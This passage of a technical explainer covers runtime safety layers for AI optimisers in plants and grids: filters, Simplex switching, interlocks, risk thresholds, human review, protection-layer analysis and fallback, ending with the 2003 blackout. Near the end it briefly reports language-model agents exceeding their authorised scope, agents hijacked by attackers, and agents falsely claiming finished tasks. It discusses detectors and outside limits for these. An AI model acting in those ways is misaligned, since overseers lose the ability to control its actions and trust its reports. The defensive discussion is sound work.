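The filter's model also has to be accurate. Suppose the pump fails when the level is 4.3 m, but the model still assumes that it removes 1 m³ a minute. If the optimiser takes as much inflow as the filter allows, the level passes 4.5 m in the second minute and 4.8 m in the sixth. An optimiser that uses the same model would not request less, because it would calculate the same outflow. The fault would show in the measurements after one minute, when the model predicts 4.34 m and the level sensor reads 4.44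 m. A filter that compares the two can raise an alarm before the tank reaches its limit.

Predictive filters have the same weakness. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) write in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a second calculation with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

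### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture switches controllers instead of correcting individual actions. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that can manage dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them. The high-performance controller runs the system while the monitor classifies its state as safe. The monitor switches to the simple controller when the system nears a state from which that controller could no longer recover.

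Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) points out that the plant stays under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs. This suits optimisers built on neural networks, which are hard to verify. The simple controller can be a single fixed manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground with a fixed roll and pull.

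In Simplex, the region from which the simple controller can certifiably recover determines how much freedom the advanced controller gets (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*). If engineers can prove recovery only from levels up to 4.0 m, the monitor has to switch at 4.0 m, even if the tank would be safe at 4.3 m. Filters interfere less at any one moment, but Jäger and colleagues warn that they can chatter, changing the command rapidly back and forth. In a plant, this would wear out valves.

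In the traditional design, the simple controller keeps control for good once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The paper's version can return control to the neural network and retrain it after it has proposed something unsafe.

### Interlocks

An interlock doesn't need to predict anything. In the tank, a float switch could cut the power to a second inlet valve when the water reaches a set height, and a spring would then close the valve, whatever the optimiser has requested or the filter has calculated.

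The engineer sets the switch's height for the worst case. If the pump has failed and the inlet can admit 4 m³ a minute, the level rises by up to 0.4 m a minute. If the valve takes half a minute to close, the level can rise another 0.2 m in that time, so the switch must act at 4.8 m or lower to keep the water below the 5 m brim. In the example of the failed pump, the switch would act in the sixth minute, after the filter had let the level pass the operating limit.

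Process plants often put such interlocks in a separate safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves. They grade the interlocks by safety integrity level, a measure of how rarely they fail when needed. Separate equipment can still fail together. If sludge in the tank blocks the level sensor and jams the float switch, neither the control system nor the interlock detects the rising water. Engineers call this a common-mode failure and reduce the risk by using different kinds of instrument, such as a float and a radar gauge.

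An interlock that monitors a single level also can't detect when readings that are each normal are dangerous together, and it usually protects the equipment by stopping production. A filter that corrects the optimiser earlier can prevent many of these stoppages, so it works well alongside an interlock.

### A runtime shield on a simulated power grid

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield in Grid2Op, a simulator developed by the French grid operator RTE. A learned policy proposed an action, such as disconnecting a line, and the shield simulated the grid one step ahead. It then calculated each line's loading *ρ*, the flow as a share of the most the line can carry without overheating, and approved the action only if

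max *ρ* ≤ *ρ*ₘₐₓ,

where the maximum is over all the lines and *ρ*ₘₐₓ is about 1. Otherwise the shield substituted another action.

Malik tried two policies, each with and without the shield. The flat policy was a single network that chose actions directly. In the hierarchical policy, a higher level proposed goals for the layout of the grid and a lower level carried them out. The table gives the results on a small grid with 14 substations, where an episode ended after 200 steps or when the grid failed.

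| Conditions | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Overrides per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (30 episodes) | Flat policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | not given |
| Normal | Shielded policy | 187.6 | 0.89 | not given |
| Normal | Random safe actions | 102.1 | 0.96 | not given |
| Line outage (20 episodes) | Flat policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Line outage | Shielded policy | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
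| Line outage | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield helped most when a line was out, roughly tripling the number of steps survived. Malik calls safety an invariant that the shield enforces, but the grid still exceeded its limits, with an average peak loading of 1.14. This may be because an outage can immediately overload another line. The shield can reject actions that would leave the overload in place, but it can't remove the overload unless an available action would do so.

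The hierarchical policy with the shield did much better, but Malik gives no outage results for the hierarchical policy alone, so the hierarchy may account for most of the improvement. Malik compares all four variants only in a test on a larger grid, where all of them survived the full 200 steps. In that test, the flat policy's average peak loading was 0.88 without the shield and 0.91 with it, which hardly supports Malik's conclusion that flat policies are insufficient.

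The paper has a single author, and all its results come from simulation, based on a few dozen episodes at most. It gives no measure of how much the results varied between episodes. The episodes were also short, at 200 steps. That is less than 17 hours if each step represents five minutes, as in the tasks that Marchesini and colleagues built on the same simulator. Episodes in those tasks last a month.

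Malik's descriptions also differ from one part of the paper to another. The loading limit is 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another. The shield is said to replace a rejected action with the nearest safe one, but elsewhere with no action. The variant with only a shield uses a learned policy in one description and random actions in another. Malik gives the larger grid 118 substations and 59 lines, but Marchesini and colleagues list a grid with 59 lines as having 36 substations. The paper also contains a leftover drafting note about replacing its figures. Because so much about what Malik ran is unclear, the results are best treated as an illustration of how a shield works.

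### Stronger evidence from grids and homes

Marchesini and colleagues tested a simpler outside rule, which left the grid alone while every line carried less than 95 percent of its capacity and let the learned program act only above that level. On the 14-substation grid, the rule raised the share of the month that one program kept the grid running from 74 to 99 percent. On a harder grid with 36 substations, the share rose only from 6 to 17 percent. The rule also applied during training, so the figures don't show how well it would work if added afterwards. They suggest that an outside rule can't make up for a program that chooses badly when lines are heavily loaded.

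*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) is the most careful of the recent grid studies. It covers filters for inverters, the devices that connect solar farms and batteries to the grid. In the simulated grid, frequency should stay close to 60 Hz, and it falls when demand exceeds generation. Each filter measures the local frequency and how fast it is changing, then adjusts the inverter's power to keep the frequency within limits. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese proved that an ideal version, with data from the whole grid, would keep within the limits on a simplified model. They also calculated how far the local version could stray from the ideal one.

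The filters were then tested on a much more detailed model than the one used to design them, to check whether errors in the design model mattered. The limits held as long as the filters' time constant, a measure of how slowly they respond, was no more than about 0.012 seconds. With slower filters, violations appeared and grew, and they began sooner in the detailed model than in the simplified one. In another test, two inverters had too little spare power to deliver their filters' corrections, and the frequency at one of them fell below the limit, so a check needs enough physical capacity to carry out its corrections as well as the authority to make them.

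This was also a simulation. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) lists several open questions, including how to guarantee that a safe action exists when power and energy are limited, and whether the grid stays stable when the filters interact with many different devices.

*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of managing energy on real equipment, but in a much smaller setting, a home. A safety layer allowed a learning program to train safely on the real system, and the study found that such layers could benefit other control methods too. However, simple rules, machine learning and optimisation all had equal costs, so in this case the learning program offered no saving to justify the added complexity.

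### Frequent overrides as a warning

During line outages, Malik's shield overrode the policy on about one step in seven, compared with about one in 800 for the hierarchical policy. Malik interprets frequent overrides as a sign that the policy is poorly matched to the constraints. Frequent overrides also make the plant more dependent on the filter. If a filter misses one unsafe proposal in a thousand and the optimiser makes 288 decisions a day, an unsafe action gets through about every 24 days when one proposal in seven is unsafe. At one in 800, this happens about once in seven or eight years.

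*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the shield intervened at every step in one configuration for a simulated hopping robot. The robot stayed perfectly safe and earned the maximum reward for staying upright, but the backup controller was controlling it the whole time. An operator who looked only at the safety record would not have known that the learned program contributed nothing.

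Overrides don't always mean the optimiser is at fault. In the corridor simulation by Kim and colleagues, the filters intervened when the robot's plan would have been safe. A rising override rate may also mean that a sensor has drifted or that the equipment no longer behaves as the model predicts. Operators therefore need a record of what the optimiser proposed, what the filter predicted and what it sent instead. Without this record, they may loosen a limit that was working as intended.

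### Limits outside a language-model agent

Tests in 2026 found that agents built on the most capable large language models sometimes exceeded their authorised scope, which is a reason to place the limits outside the agent. A limit written in the agent's prompt depends on the model to interpret and follow it. A control system that accepts changes to only twelve setpoints, and rejects any value outside their permitted ranges, enforces its limits whatever text the model produces.

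*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise argues that controllers built on foundation models should not have unconstrained authority over safety-critical behaviour. It proposes a Simplex arrangement in which the model-based controller acts only while a monitor finds that the safety conditions hold, and a verified controller takes over when they don't. In this arrangement, the agent must have no access to the monitor's settings or to any account that could change them.

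## Risk thresholds that trigger a response

A risk threshold triggers a response rather than ruling out an action, as a constraint does. In the tank described earlier, the operating limit of 4.5 m ruled out any inflow that would take the water higher. The operator could also set a threshold at 4.2 m, which is within the limit but leaves less room than usual for a mistake. When the water reached that level, the control system would alert someone, slow the inlet or hand over to a simpler controller.

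A threshold needs an agreed response as well as a number. A screen that turns red at 4.2 m is only an indicator if nobody has decided what happens next. One measure can have several thresholds, each triggering a stronger response than the last, as grid operators do with network frequency. Official guidance also advises companies to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control.

### What to measure

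The table gives possible thresholds for a chiller plant. The numbers are illustrative.

| Measure | Example of a threshold | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a limit | Water within 0.5 °C of its limit | How fast the water is warming |
| Time to violation | Limit less than 15 minutes away at the present rate | A sudden change in the rate |
| Probability of a breach | More than 2 percent in the next 15 minutes | How bad the breach would be |
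| Expected loss | More than 400 euros per decision | Rare disasters that barely move the average |
| Average loss in the worst cases | More than 30,000 euros in the worst 5 percent of forecasts | Events missing from the forecasts |
| Model uncertainty | Networks' predictions differ by more than 0.3 °C | Errors that all the networks share |
| Drift from the training data | Weather hotter than any in the training data | Changes in quantities nobody monitors |

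Time to violation is the distance to the limit divided by the rate of approach. Water that is 0.5 °C below its limit and warming by 0.1 °C a minute reaches it in five minutes. At 0.01 °C a minute it takes fifty minutes, which is long enough to call an engineer.

Conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases, can distinguish between two plans with the same expected loss. Suppose a purchasing optimiser tests two ordering plans against 100 equally likely demand forecasts. Plan A loses 20,000 euros in ten of them, plan B loses 200,000 euros in one, and neither loses anything in the rest. Both have an expected loss of 2,000 euros. Over the five worst forecasts, however, plan A loses an average of 20,000 euros and plan B an average of 40,000, so with a threshold of 30,000 euros, only plan B goes to a person. The weakness of this measure is that it depends on very few cases. Plan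 B's entire figure comes from one forecast, and if the planners had left that forecast out, plan B would have looked free of risk.

Model uncertainty and drift both concern how far to trust the optimiser's predictions. Agreement among BCOOLER's ten networks was no guarantee of accuracy, so drift needs a trigger of its own. The trigger can compare current conditions with the range in the training data, or compare each prediction with what then happened. Small errors in one direction are easy to overlook one at a time, so engineers often add them up with a running total called a cumulative sum:

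*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − *k*),

where *e*ₜ is the measured temperature minus the predicted one and *k* is an error small enough to ignore. Suppose *k* is 0.1 °C and the trigger is a total above 0.5 °C. If the water starts to come out 0.2 °C warmer than predicted at every reading, the total grows by 0.1 each time and passes the trigger at the sixth reading, after half an hour. A trigger that looked for a single error of 0.5 °C would never respond.

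The cause could be a worn machine, a new season or a faulty sensor. If the sensor is faulty, retraining the optimiser straight away would train it on false readings. It is safer to narrow the operating envelope or return to the old rules until an engineer has found the cause.

### When a person should review a decision

Suppose an optimiser proposes a purchase order that would cost the company 200,000 euros if it were wrong, and a review costs 400 euros in staff time and delay. If *p* is the probability of an error, placing the order without review has an expected cost of 200,000*p*. A review costs 400 euros either way, assuming for now that the reviewer catches every error. Review is therefore cheaper when

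200,000*p* > 400, or *p* > 0.002.

The company should refer the order if it has more than a 0.2 percent chance of being wrong. If an error would cost only 2,000 euros, the threshold rises to 20 percent. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces the rule to Chow's 1970 work on programs that sort cases into categories. Such a program should decline to decide when the expected loss from deciding exceeds the cost of declining.

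Real reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a share *h*, the threshold becomes 400/(200,000*h*), which is 0.25 percent when *h* is 0.8. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-benefit payments in which AI flagged likely errors and a failed correction still used up the reviewer's time. When the reviewers' success rate rose from 60 to 100 percent, the number of jurisdictions that met their error target rose from 17 to 21, or from 24 to 27 if unflagged cases also received ordinary review. With that added review, errors the AI missed did less damage than failed corrections, because ordinary review could still find the missed errors, but nobody looked at flagged cases again.

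Limited reviewer time raises the threshold. Suppose 300 orders a day have more than a 0.2 percent chance of being wrong, each with 200,000 euros at stake, and the reviewers have time for only 100. They should take the 100 with the highest expected loss. If the last of these has a 0.9 percent chance of being wrong, 0.9 percent is the new threshold. Franc and colleagues prove that a cap on referrals leads to the same kind of rule, with a cut-off that depends on the cap. In this example, there is a good argument for hiring another reviewer, because the company lets through orders with an expected loss of up to 1,800 euros when a review costs 400 euros.

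Who does the review also matters. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, estimated each reviewer's chance of error and assigned cases within each person's capacity. Their method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent compared with simpler methods, though the nine fraud analysts in each test team were simulated.

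When a loss, such as an injury, has no agreed price, a company can instead set a maximum error rate for the decisions that go through without review, and review as few decisions as that rate allows. Franc and colleagues show that the best way to do this is also to refer every decision above a certain level of risk.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose an optimiser makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are bad. A detector catches 95 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good ones. On an average day it flags 9.5 bad decisions and 199.8 good ones, so fewer than 1 in 20 flagged decisions are bad. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this the base-rate trap. Good decisions are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than true ones.

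The flags can still be worth reviewing. At 400 euros each, 209 reviews cost about 84,000 euros a day, and they prevent losses of up to 1.9 million euros if every bad decision costs 200,000. Keeping reviewers attentive is the harder problem. A reviewer who sees 21 false alarms for every real error may start approving cases without reading them, and can miss an urgent message in an alarm flood.

A stricter detector produces fewer false alarms but misses more errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives a formula for this trade-off when the noise in the evidence follows a bell curve. In simplified notation, it is

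probability of a miss = Φ(*a* − *d*),

where *a* is the height of the alarm level above normal, *d* is the size of the error, and both are in standard deviations of the noise. Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*. The detector in the example corresponds to *a* = 2.05 and *d* = 3.70. Raising *a* to 2.88 cuts the false flags from about 200 a day to 20, and more than a quarter of the remaining flags are real. However, the detector now misses 21 percent of bad decisions instead of 5 percent. That adds about 310,000 euros a day in losses to save about 73,000 in reviews. On these figures the company should keep the detector with more false alarms, provided its reviewers can stay alert.

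Tests on language-model agents show how much the share of alerts that are false depends on how common the problem is. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined programs that detect when an attacker has taken over an agent. One program ranked a random attack above a random harmless run 88 percent of the time. With attacks in 2 percent of runs and the alarm level set to catch 80 percent of them, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1 percent, the rate in the example above, the calculation gave about one true alert in 250.

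The share of alerts that were true also depended on the mix of harmless runs. With attacks at 2 percent, it was 11.7 percent when the harmless runs were all ordinary, but only 3.9 percent when they were all hard to tell from attacks. A company that buys a detector should therefore test it on its own decisions, including unusual but correct ones.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a better result on a more common error, in which an agent claims to have finished a task when it has not. Reviewing the most suspicious 10 percent of runs found 72 percent of these errors, and half of the flagged runs were false alarms. Those figures imply that about 7 percent of all runs contained the error, roughly seventy times the rate in the purchasing example. A language model judge found only 13 percent of the errors with the same amount of review.

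### Warning levels and trip levels

Sending a case to a reviewer works when the decision can wait. Fast-moving equipment needs thresholds that leave enough time for the response, and engineers often set two of them. At the warning level a person has time to act, and at the trip level the equipment stops automatically. The engineer works backwards from the limit, as with the float switch in the earlier tank:

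threshold = limit − rate of approach × response time.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance published after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, includes a worked example of setting trip and warning levels. A tank 20 m high holds 10,000 m³ and fills at up to 1,200 m³ an hour. The automatic trip takes two minutes to stop the flow, during which another 40 m³ enters and the level rises by 0.08 m, so the trip level is 19.92 m. Responding to the warning takes five minutes, during which the level rises by 0.2 m, so the warning level is 19.72 m. Surges during filling may require a larger margin.

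The warning and trip levels depend on the maximum inflow. If an optimiser gained control of a second pump and doubled the flow, the operator would have only two and a half minutes between the warning and the trip. The tank would then overflow, because 80 m³ would enter after the trip before the flow stopped, and there is room for only 40 m³ above the trip level. Anyone who widens an optimiser's operating envelope therefore has to recalculate the thresholds.

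The response time should be based on how long operators take in practice. In another example from the guidance, a company timed its staff in emergency exercises and then allowed ten minutes for every tank. An operator has to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out, and may never have seen that alarm before.

### Hysteresis

A reading that hovers around a threshold can start and stop the response repeatedly. Suppose the old rules take over a chiller plant whenever the water is warmer than 44.5°F, and successive readings are 44.4, 44.6, 44.4 and 44.6. With a single threshold, control switches at every reading after the first, and the machines may have to adjust each time. Hysteresis prevents this by using a different level to end the response. If the optimiser regains control only when the water is below 43.5°F, the same four readings cause one handover.

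Alarm engineers call the gap between the level that triggers an alarm and the level that clears it a deadband. It should be a little larger than the noise in the signal. In a worked question from ISA, the International Society of Automation, the best deadband for a pressure signal with just under 2 percent noise is 2 percent. A deadband of 1 percent would let the alarm switch on and off repeatedly, while 10 percent would keep it on until the pressure had fallen back to its normal value. exida's *Why should I use an alarm deadband* lists starting values from an industry guide (5 percent for flow, 2 percent for level and pressure, 1 percent for temperature) and advises engineers to tune them to the signal.

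A delay can also filter out brief spikes. OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* describes a motor that briefly draws a large current as it starts. The alarm sounds only if the current stays high for a set time. However, delays reduce the time available to respond. A three-minute delay on the fuel tank's warning would leave the operator two minutes to respond instead of five.

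For an optimiser, it may be safest to require a person to end the response, as in the chiller trial after a manual shut-off. This suits faults with an unknown cause, because a normal reading doesn't prove that the fault has gone.

### Layer-of-protection analysis

Both the warning and the trip can fail. Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how often a fault would get past every safeguard and cause an accident. The engineer multiplies the yearly frequency of the fault by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. The result is the expected number of accidents a year, which the engineer compares with a target to work out how reliable a new safeguard has to be.

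Suppose faults in an optimiser raise the pressure in a vessel to a dangerous level 0.5 times a year. The operator fails to respond 1 time in 10, and a mechanical relief device fails 1 time in 100. The company will accept at most 0.00001 accidents a year. The table also shows the result if a new version of the optimiser has ten times as many faults.

| Step | Original version | Ten times as many faults |
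|---|---|---|
| Optimiser faults a year | 0.5 | 5 |
| After operator response (× 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| After relief device (× 0.01) | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Target | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| A further layer may fail at most | 1 time in 50 | 1 time in 500 |

The further layer would usually be an automatic trip in a separate safety system. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in process plants, grades them by safety integrity level (SIL). Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a compendium from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the levels for functions that have to act less than once a year on average:

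| Level | Probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The original optimiser needs a trip in the SIL 1 range, and the new version needs one in the SIL 2 range, which has stricter requirements for equipment, software and testing. A SIL 1 rating doesn't guarantee that a trip meets the target. A trip that fails 1 time in 20 is also in the SIL 1 range, but it would leave 0.000025 accidents a year, more than twice the target. If the trip acted before the operator, the new version would trigger it five times a year, and under the standard its SIL would then depend on dangerous failures per hour instead.

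The target covers the accident, whatever starts it. If a jammed valve also raises the pressure 0.1 times a year, and the same layers apply, the total for the original version rises from 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the trip must fail no more than 1 time in 60 to meet the target. Leaving out a cause makes a plant look safer than it is. HSE, the British safety regulator, looked for such problems in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. According to the fuel storage guidance, the studies it reviewed had not covered all the possible causes, so they may have underestimated how often the protection would have to work.

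The guidance also warns that the number of tank fillings a year can change for commercial reasons without anyone revisiting the analysis. An optimiser could make that change by itself, for example by switching to smaller, more frequent deliveries to save on storage, and each extra filling is another opportunity for human error.

### Why an optimiser can't count as protection against its own faults

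Multiplying the layers' probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose an optimiser has its own check, which missed only 1 unsafe action in 50 in tests. Entering this check in the table as the missing layer would bring the result down to the target. But if the fault that produces the unsafe action also disables the check, the check prevents none of those accidents, and the plant still has 0.0005 accidents a year, fifty times the target.

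The rules for ordinary control systems already account for this. Lundteigen allows engineers to assume that the control system prevents at most nine accidents in ten, and none if the fault started in the control system itself. The fuel storage guidance allows them to assume some protection in that case, but only from a part of the system that the analyst can show is sufficiently independent of the fault. An optimiser that adjusts setpoints would be part of the control system under either approach.

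The guidance also limits how reliable a company may claim an ordinary control system to be. The company may not claim a rate below 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or about one every eleven years, even if the plant's records look better. For an operator's response to an ordinary alarm, the lowest failure probability it may claim is 1 in 10. If the operator's own mistake started the event, the most cautious approach does not count the same person's response to the alarm as protection. Similar caution is needed when operators have come to rely on software to tell them when to act, because they may notice nothing when the software is wrong.

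A separate AI program would avoid some of the shared faults, but Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, does not permit AI in safety functions. Engineers cannot review a trained model line by line against an explicit specification, and its behaviour may be hard to predict. A 2024 technical report describes possible ways to use AI in safety functions, and standards bodies are developing it further.

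Buncefield shows that safeguards can be in place without providing real protection. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research service, one cause was that safety-related alarms ran on the operational control system. The company that installed and maintained the high-level switch also did not understand that the switch's design made it unsuitable as an independent safeguard.

### When the probabilities are guesses

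A target of 0.00001 accidents a year means one accident in 100,000 years, which no company can test by waiting. The probabilities in the review rule are uncertain too. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the exact knowledge Chow's rule needs is impossible to obtain in practice, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that these probabilities are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks.

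The review rule can tolerate much of this uncertainty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule requires knowing only whether a probability is above or below the threshold. Under a 0.2 percent threshold, an order goes to a reviewer whether its chance of error is 3 percent or 6 percent. If the number of reviewers is fixed, the company only needs to rank the orders correctly. It can also use the errors reviewers find each week to correct its estimates.

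Accidents that nobody has seen provide no such feedback, so engineers use conservative bounds instead. If a layer passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its failure probability is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Showing that a trip fails less than 1 time in 50 therefore takes about 150 tests without a failure, and 1 time in 500 takes about 1,500. The limits on credit for operators and control systems are also conservative bounds. A company can add a further margin by designing for more faults than it expects. In the example above, a SIL 2 trip that fails at most 1 time in 500 would still meet the target if faults were ten times as frequent as the estimated 0.5 a year.

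None of these methods helps much against common-mode failures. Suppose one optimiser fault in 1,000 comes with a network failure that silences the operator's alarm and disables the trip, and the relief device is too small for the resulting pressure. Those faults alone would cause 0.0005 accidents a year, fifty times the target, however reliable each layer had been in separate tests.

Stress tests can show which layers of protection would fail in a severe event, without any estimate of the event's probability. Engineers choose an event, such as losing the network during a heatwave while the main sensor reads low, and simulate it or rehearse it on site. The test's usefulness depends on which event they choose, but a plant that fails has a problem to fix, however unlikely the event is.

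## Escalation and fallback

Escalation transfers a decision, and the information needed to make it, to a person or body with more authority. An alarm only draws attention to a problem. An override replaces one of the optimiser's actions with another and can do so without human involvement, as when the filter on the tank cut a requested inflow from 4 m³ a minute to 3. A shutdown stops the equipment, and an interlock can trigger it without a human decision.

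If the water in a chiller plant drifts towards its 45°F limit, a filter may override a setpoint, an alarm may sound and an interlock may stop a machine. The same event becomes an escalation only when the duty engineer has to decide whether the optimiser should keep running.

### A complete procedure

The table sets out an escalation procedure for a chiller plant. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Example |
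|---|---|
| Trigger | Water likely to pass 45°F within 30 minutes, or more than 5 overrides in the last 50 actions |
| Recipient | Duty engineer, then the site manager after five minutes |
| Information sent | Sensor readings and their trend, time left, the optimiser's recent proposals, what the filter sent instead, the available responses |
| Time allowed | Ten minutes in total |
| If nobody answers | The old rules take over the chillers |
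| Return to automatic operation | An engineer has found the cause and checked a day of the optimiser's advice |

Whoever receives an escalation needs the authority to order the most drastic response on the list. If the duty engineer has to call a manager before stopping a chiller, the call delays the response. In US grid operation, reliability coordinators hold the ultimate authority over reliability and stability, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). On an assembly line, pulling an andon cord calls a team leader, and an unusual purchase order goes to a manager whose spending limit covers it.

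An escalation message should contain the raw measurements as well as the optimiser's interpretation of them, because a faulty model can produce a plausible explanation of its own mistake. It should also state what will happen if the recipient does nothing. Silence must never count as approval, since people are least likely to answer when they are already dealing with an emergency.

### A ladder of responses

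An engineer who doubts the optimiser can often tighten its limits instead of stopping the plant. If BCOOLER's predictions started to drift, for example, the engineer could narrow the allowed range for a chiller's water temperature from 40–52°F to 42–46°F and keep some of the savings while looking for the cause.

If individual choices look doubtful, the engineer can return the optimiser to advisory mode and approve each action. With a decision every five minutes, staff could keep this up for an hour or two but hardly for a week. A stronger response is to withdraw the optimiser and let the fallback run the machines. If the fallback can't keep the plant within its limits either, the plant must enter its safe state, in which it can remain without causing harm while staff resolve the problem.

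Staff don't have to follow these escalation steps in order. If the main sensor has failed, a narrower operating envelope doesn't help, and a person approving each action would be relying on the same false readings. The plant should go straight to a fallback that doesn't use the sensor. Control software can escalate automatically, but a person should decide when to return control to the optimiser.

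Sometimes even a well-chosen action can't keep a plant running. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated an acetone plant and let language-model agents choose the actions an operator would normally take. Without intervention, 18 of the 20 scenarios they tested, each with one or more faults, ended in a plant stop. In four scenarios the plant had lost cooling to a condenser, and none of the single actions they evaluated would have allowed it to recover. Asking an operator to approve these actions one after another would only have wasted time, although a combination of actions might have worked.

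### The time test

A person can be responsible for a response only if there is enough time to carry it out:

detection + notification + diagnosis + action < time to violation.

Suppose a power line is carrying more than its normal load, and the equipment can stand this for 30 minutes. The control system takes 1 minute to confirm that the reading isn't a brief spike, and the operator takes 2 minutes to see and open the message. Diagnosis takes 5 minutes. Changing the output of several power stations to relieve the line takes another 10. The total is 18 minutes, which leaves 12 to spare, so the decision can go to a person.

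The same figures determine how long to wait for an answer. Diagnosis and action take 15 minutes together, so somebody must have opened the message by minute 15. If nobody has, the control system should act by itself. If somebody has answered but the line is still overloaded, a control system that can disconnect enough customers in 2 minutes must start by minute 28.

Engineers should use slow response times here, not averages. If diagnosis usually takes 5 minutes but takes 20 one time in ten, the total in those cases is 33 minutes, and the line exceeds its limit unless the automatic action comes first.

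A voltage disturbance can develop too quickly for an operator to respond. If the voltage is 4 seconds from the level at which generators disconnect, an operator, however well trained, would barely have started to read the message before they do. A local controller that detects the fall in 0.1 seconds and responds within another 0.5 would act with more than 3 seconds left. People still choose the controller's settings beforehand and decide afterwards when normal operation can resume. At this speed, that is the only way to meet a legal duty of human oversight.

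### How a fallback takes over

The change from optimiser to fallback can itself disturb a plant. Many simple controllers calculate their output as

*u* = *Ke* + *I*,

where *e* is the gap between the setpoint and the measurement, *K* is a fixed multiplier and *I* is a weighted running total of past gaps. Suppose the optimiser has left a cooling valve 60 percent open. For the fallback controller, *Ke* is now 5, and *I* is still 20 from the last time it ran. If it takes over with those values, the valve moves at once from 60 to 25 percent open.

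Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer. At the handover, the software resets the running total to 60 − 5 = 55, so the fallback's first output is 60 percent. The valve then moves only as the controller responds to new measurements.

Setpoints can also need a gradual transfer. If the optimiser's target for the water was 47°F and the old rules use 44°F, a sudden change may start several machines at once. Lowering the target by half a degree every five minutes spreads the change over half an hour. However, the transfer should not be gradual when the current output is dangerous. If the optimiser has left an inlet open and the tank is about to overflow, the valve should close immediately.

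A fallback also has to work on the day it takes over. A plant may have gained a new chiller or lost a sensor since anyone last used the old rules. The chiller trial happened to avoid this problem because the rules ran the plant on alternate days. In ordinary use, staff have to schedule practice handovers. After twelve monthly handovers without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident only that the fallback fails less than about one time in four. Lowering that limit to one in twenty takes five years of monthly tests without a failure. Using the old rules one day a month would lose about 3 percent of the optimiser's savings.

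A system's safe state depends on whether it can stop. A packaging machine can stop and wait for an engineer, and a retailer can usually hold an order for a day. Some chemical reactors need cooling even after production has stopped. A power grid can't stop without causing the harm its operators are trying to prevent, so their last resort is to disconnect some customers and keep supplying the others.

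Systems that can't stop need a fallback that people can operate. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) argues that when a fault occurs under full AI control, operators must be able to return to lower levels of automation, with the finest possible control over individual functions. This requires keeping manual controls in place and making sure staff still know how to use them.

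### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The North American blackout of August 2003 is a well-documented failure of escalation, although no optimiser caused it. It affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the *Interim Report* (2003). The trouble started in Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy.

Shortly after 14:14, the software that produced alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. Measurements kept arriving, but no new alarms appeared, and the system had no alarm to report this failure. The operators assumed that nothing important had changed.

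At 14:41 the server running FirstEnergy's alarm software failed, and a backup server took over automatically. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Bumpless transfer harmlessly copies a valve's position, but this transfer copied the fault. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about both failures. By 15:08 they had restarted the first server and thought they had fixed it, but they didn't check with the control room whether the alarms were working.

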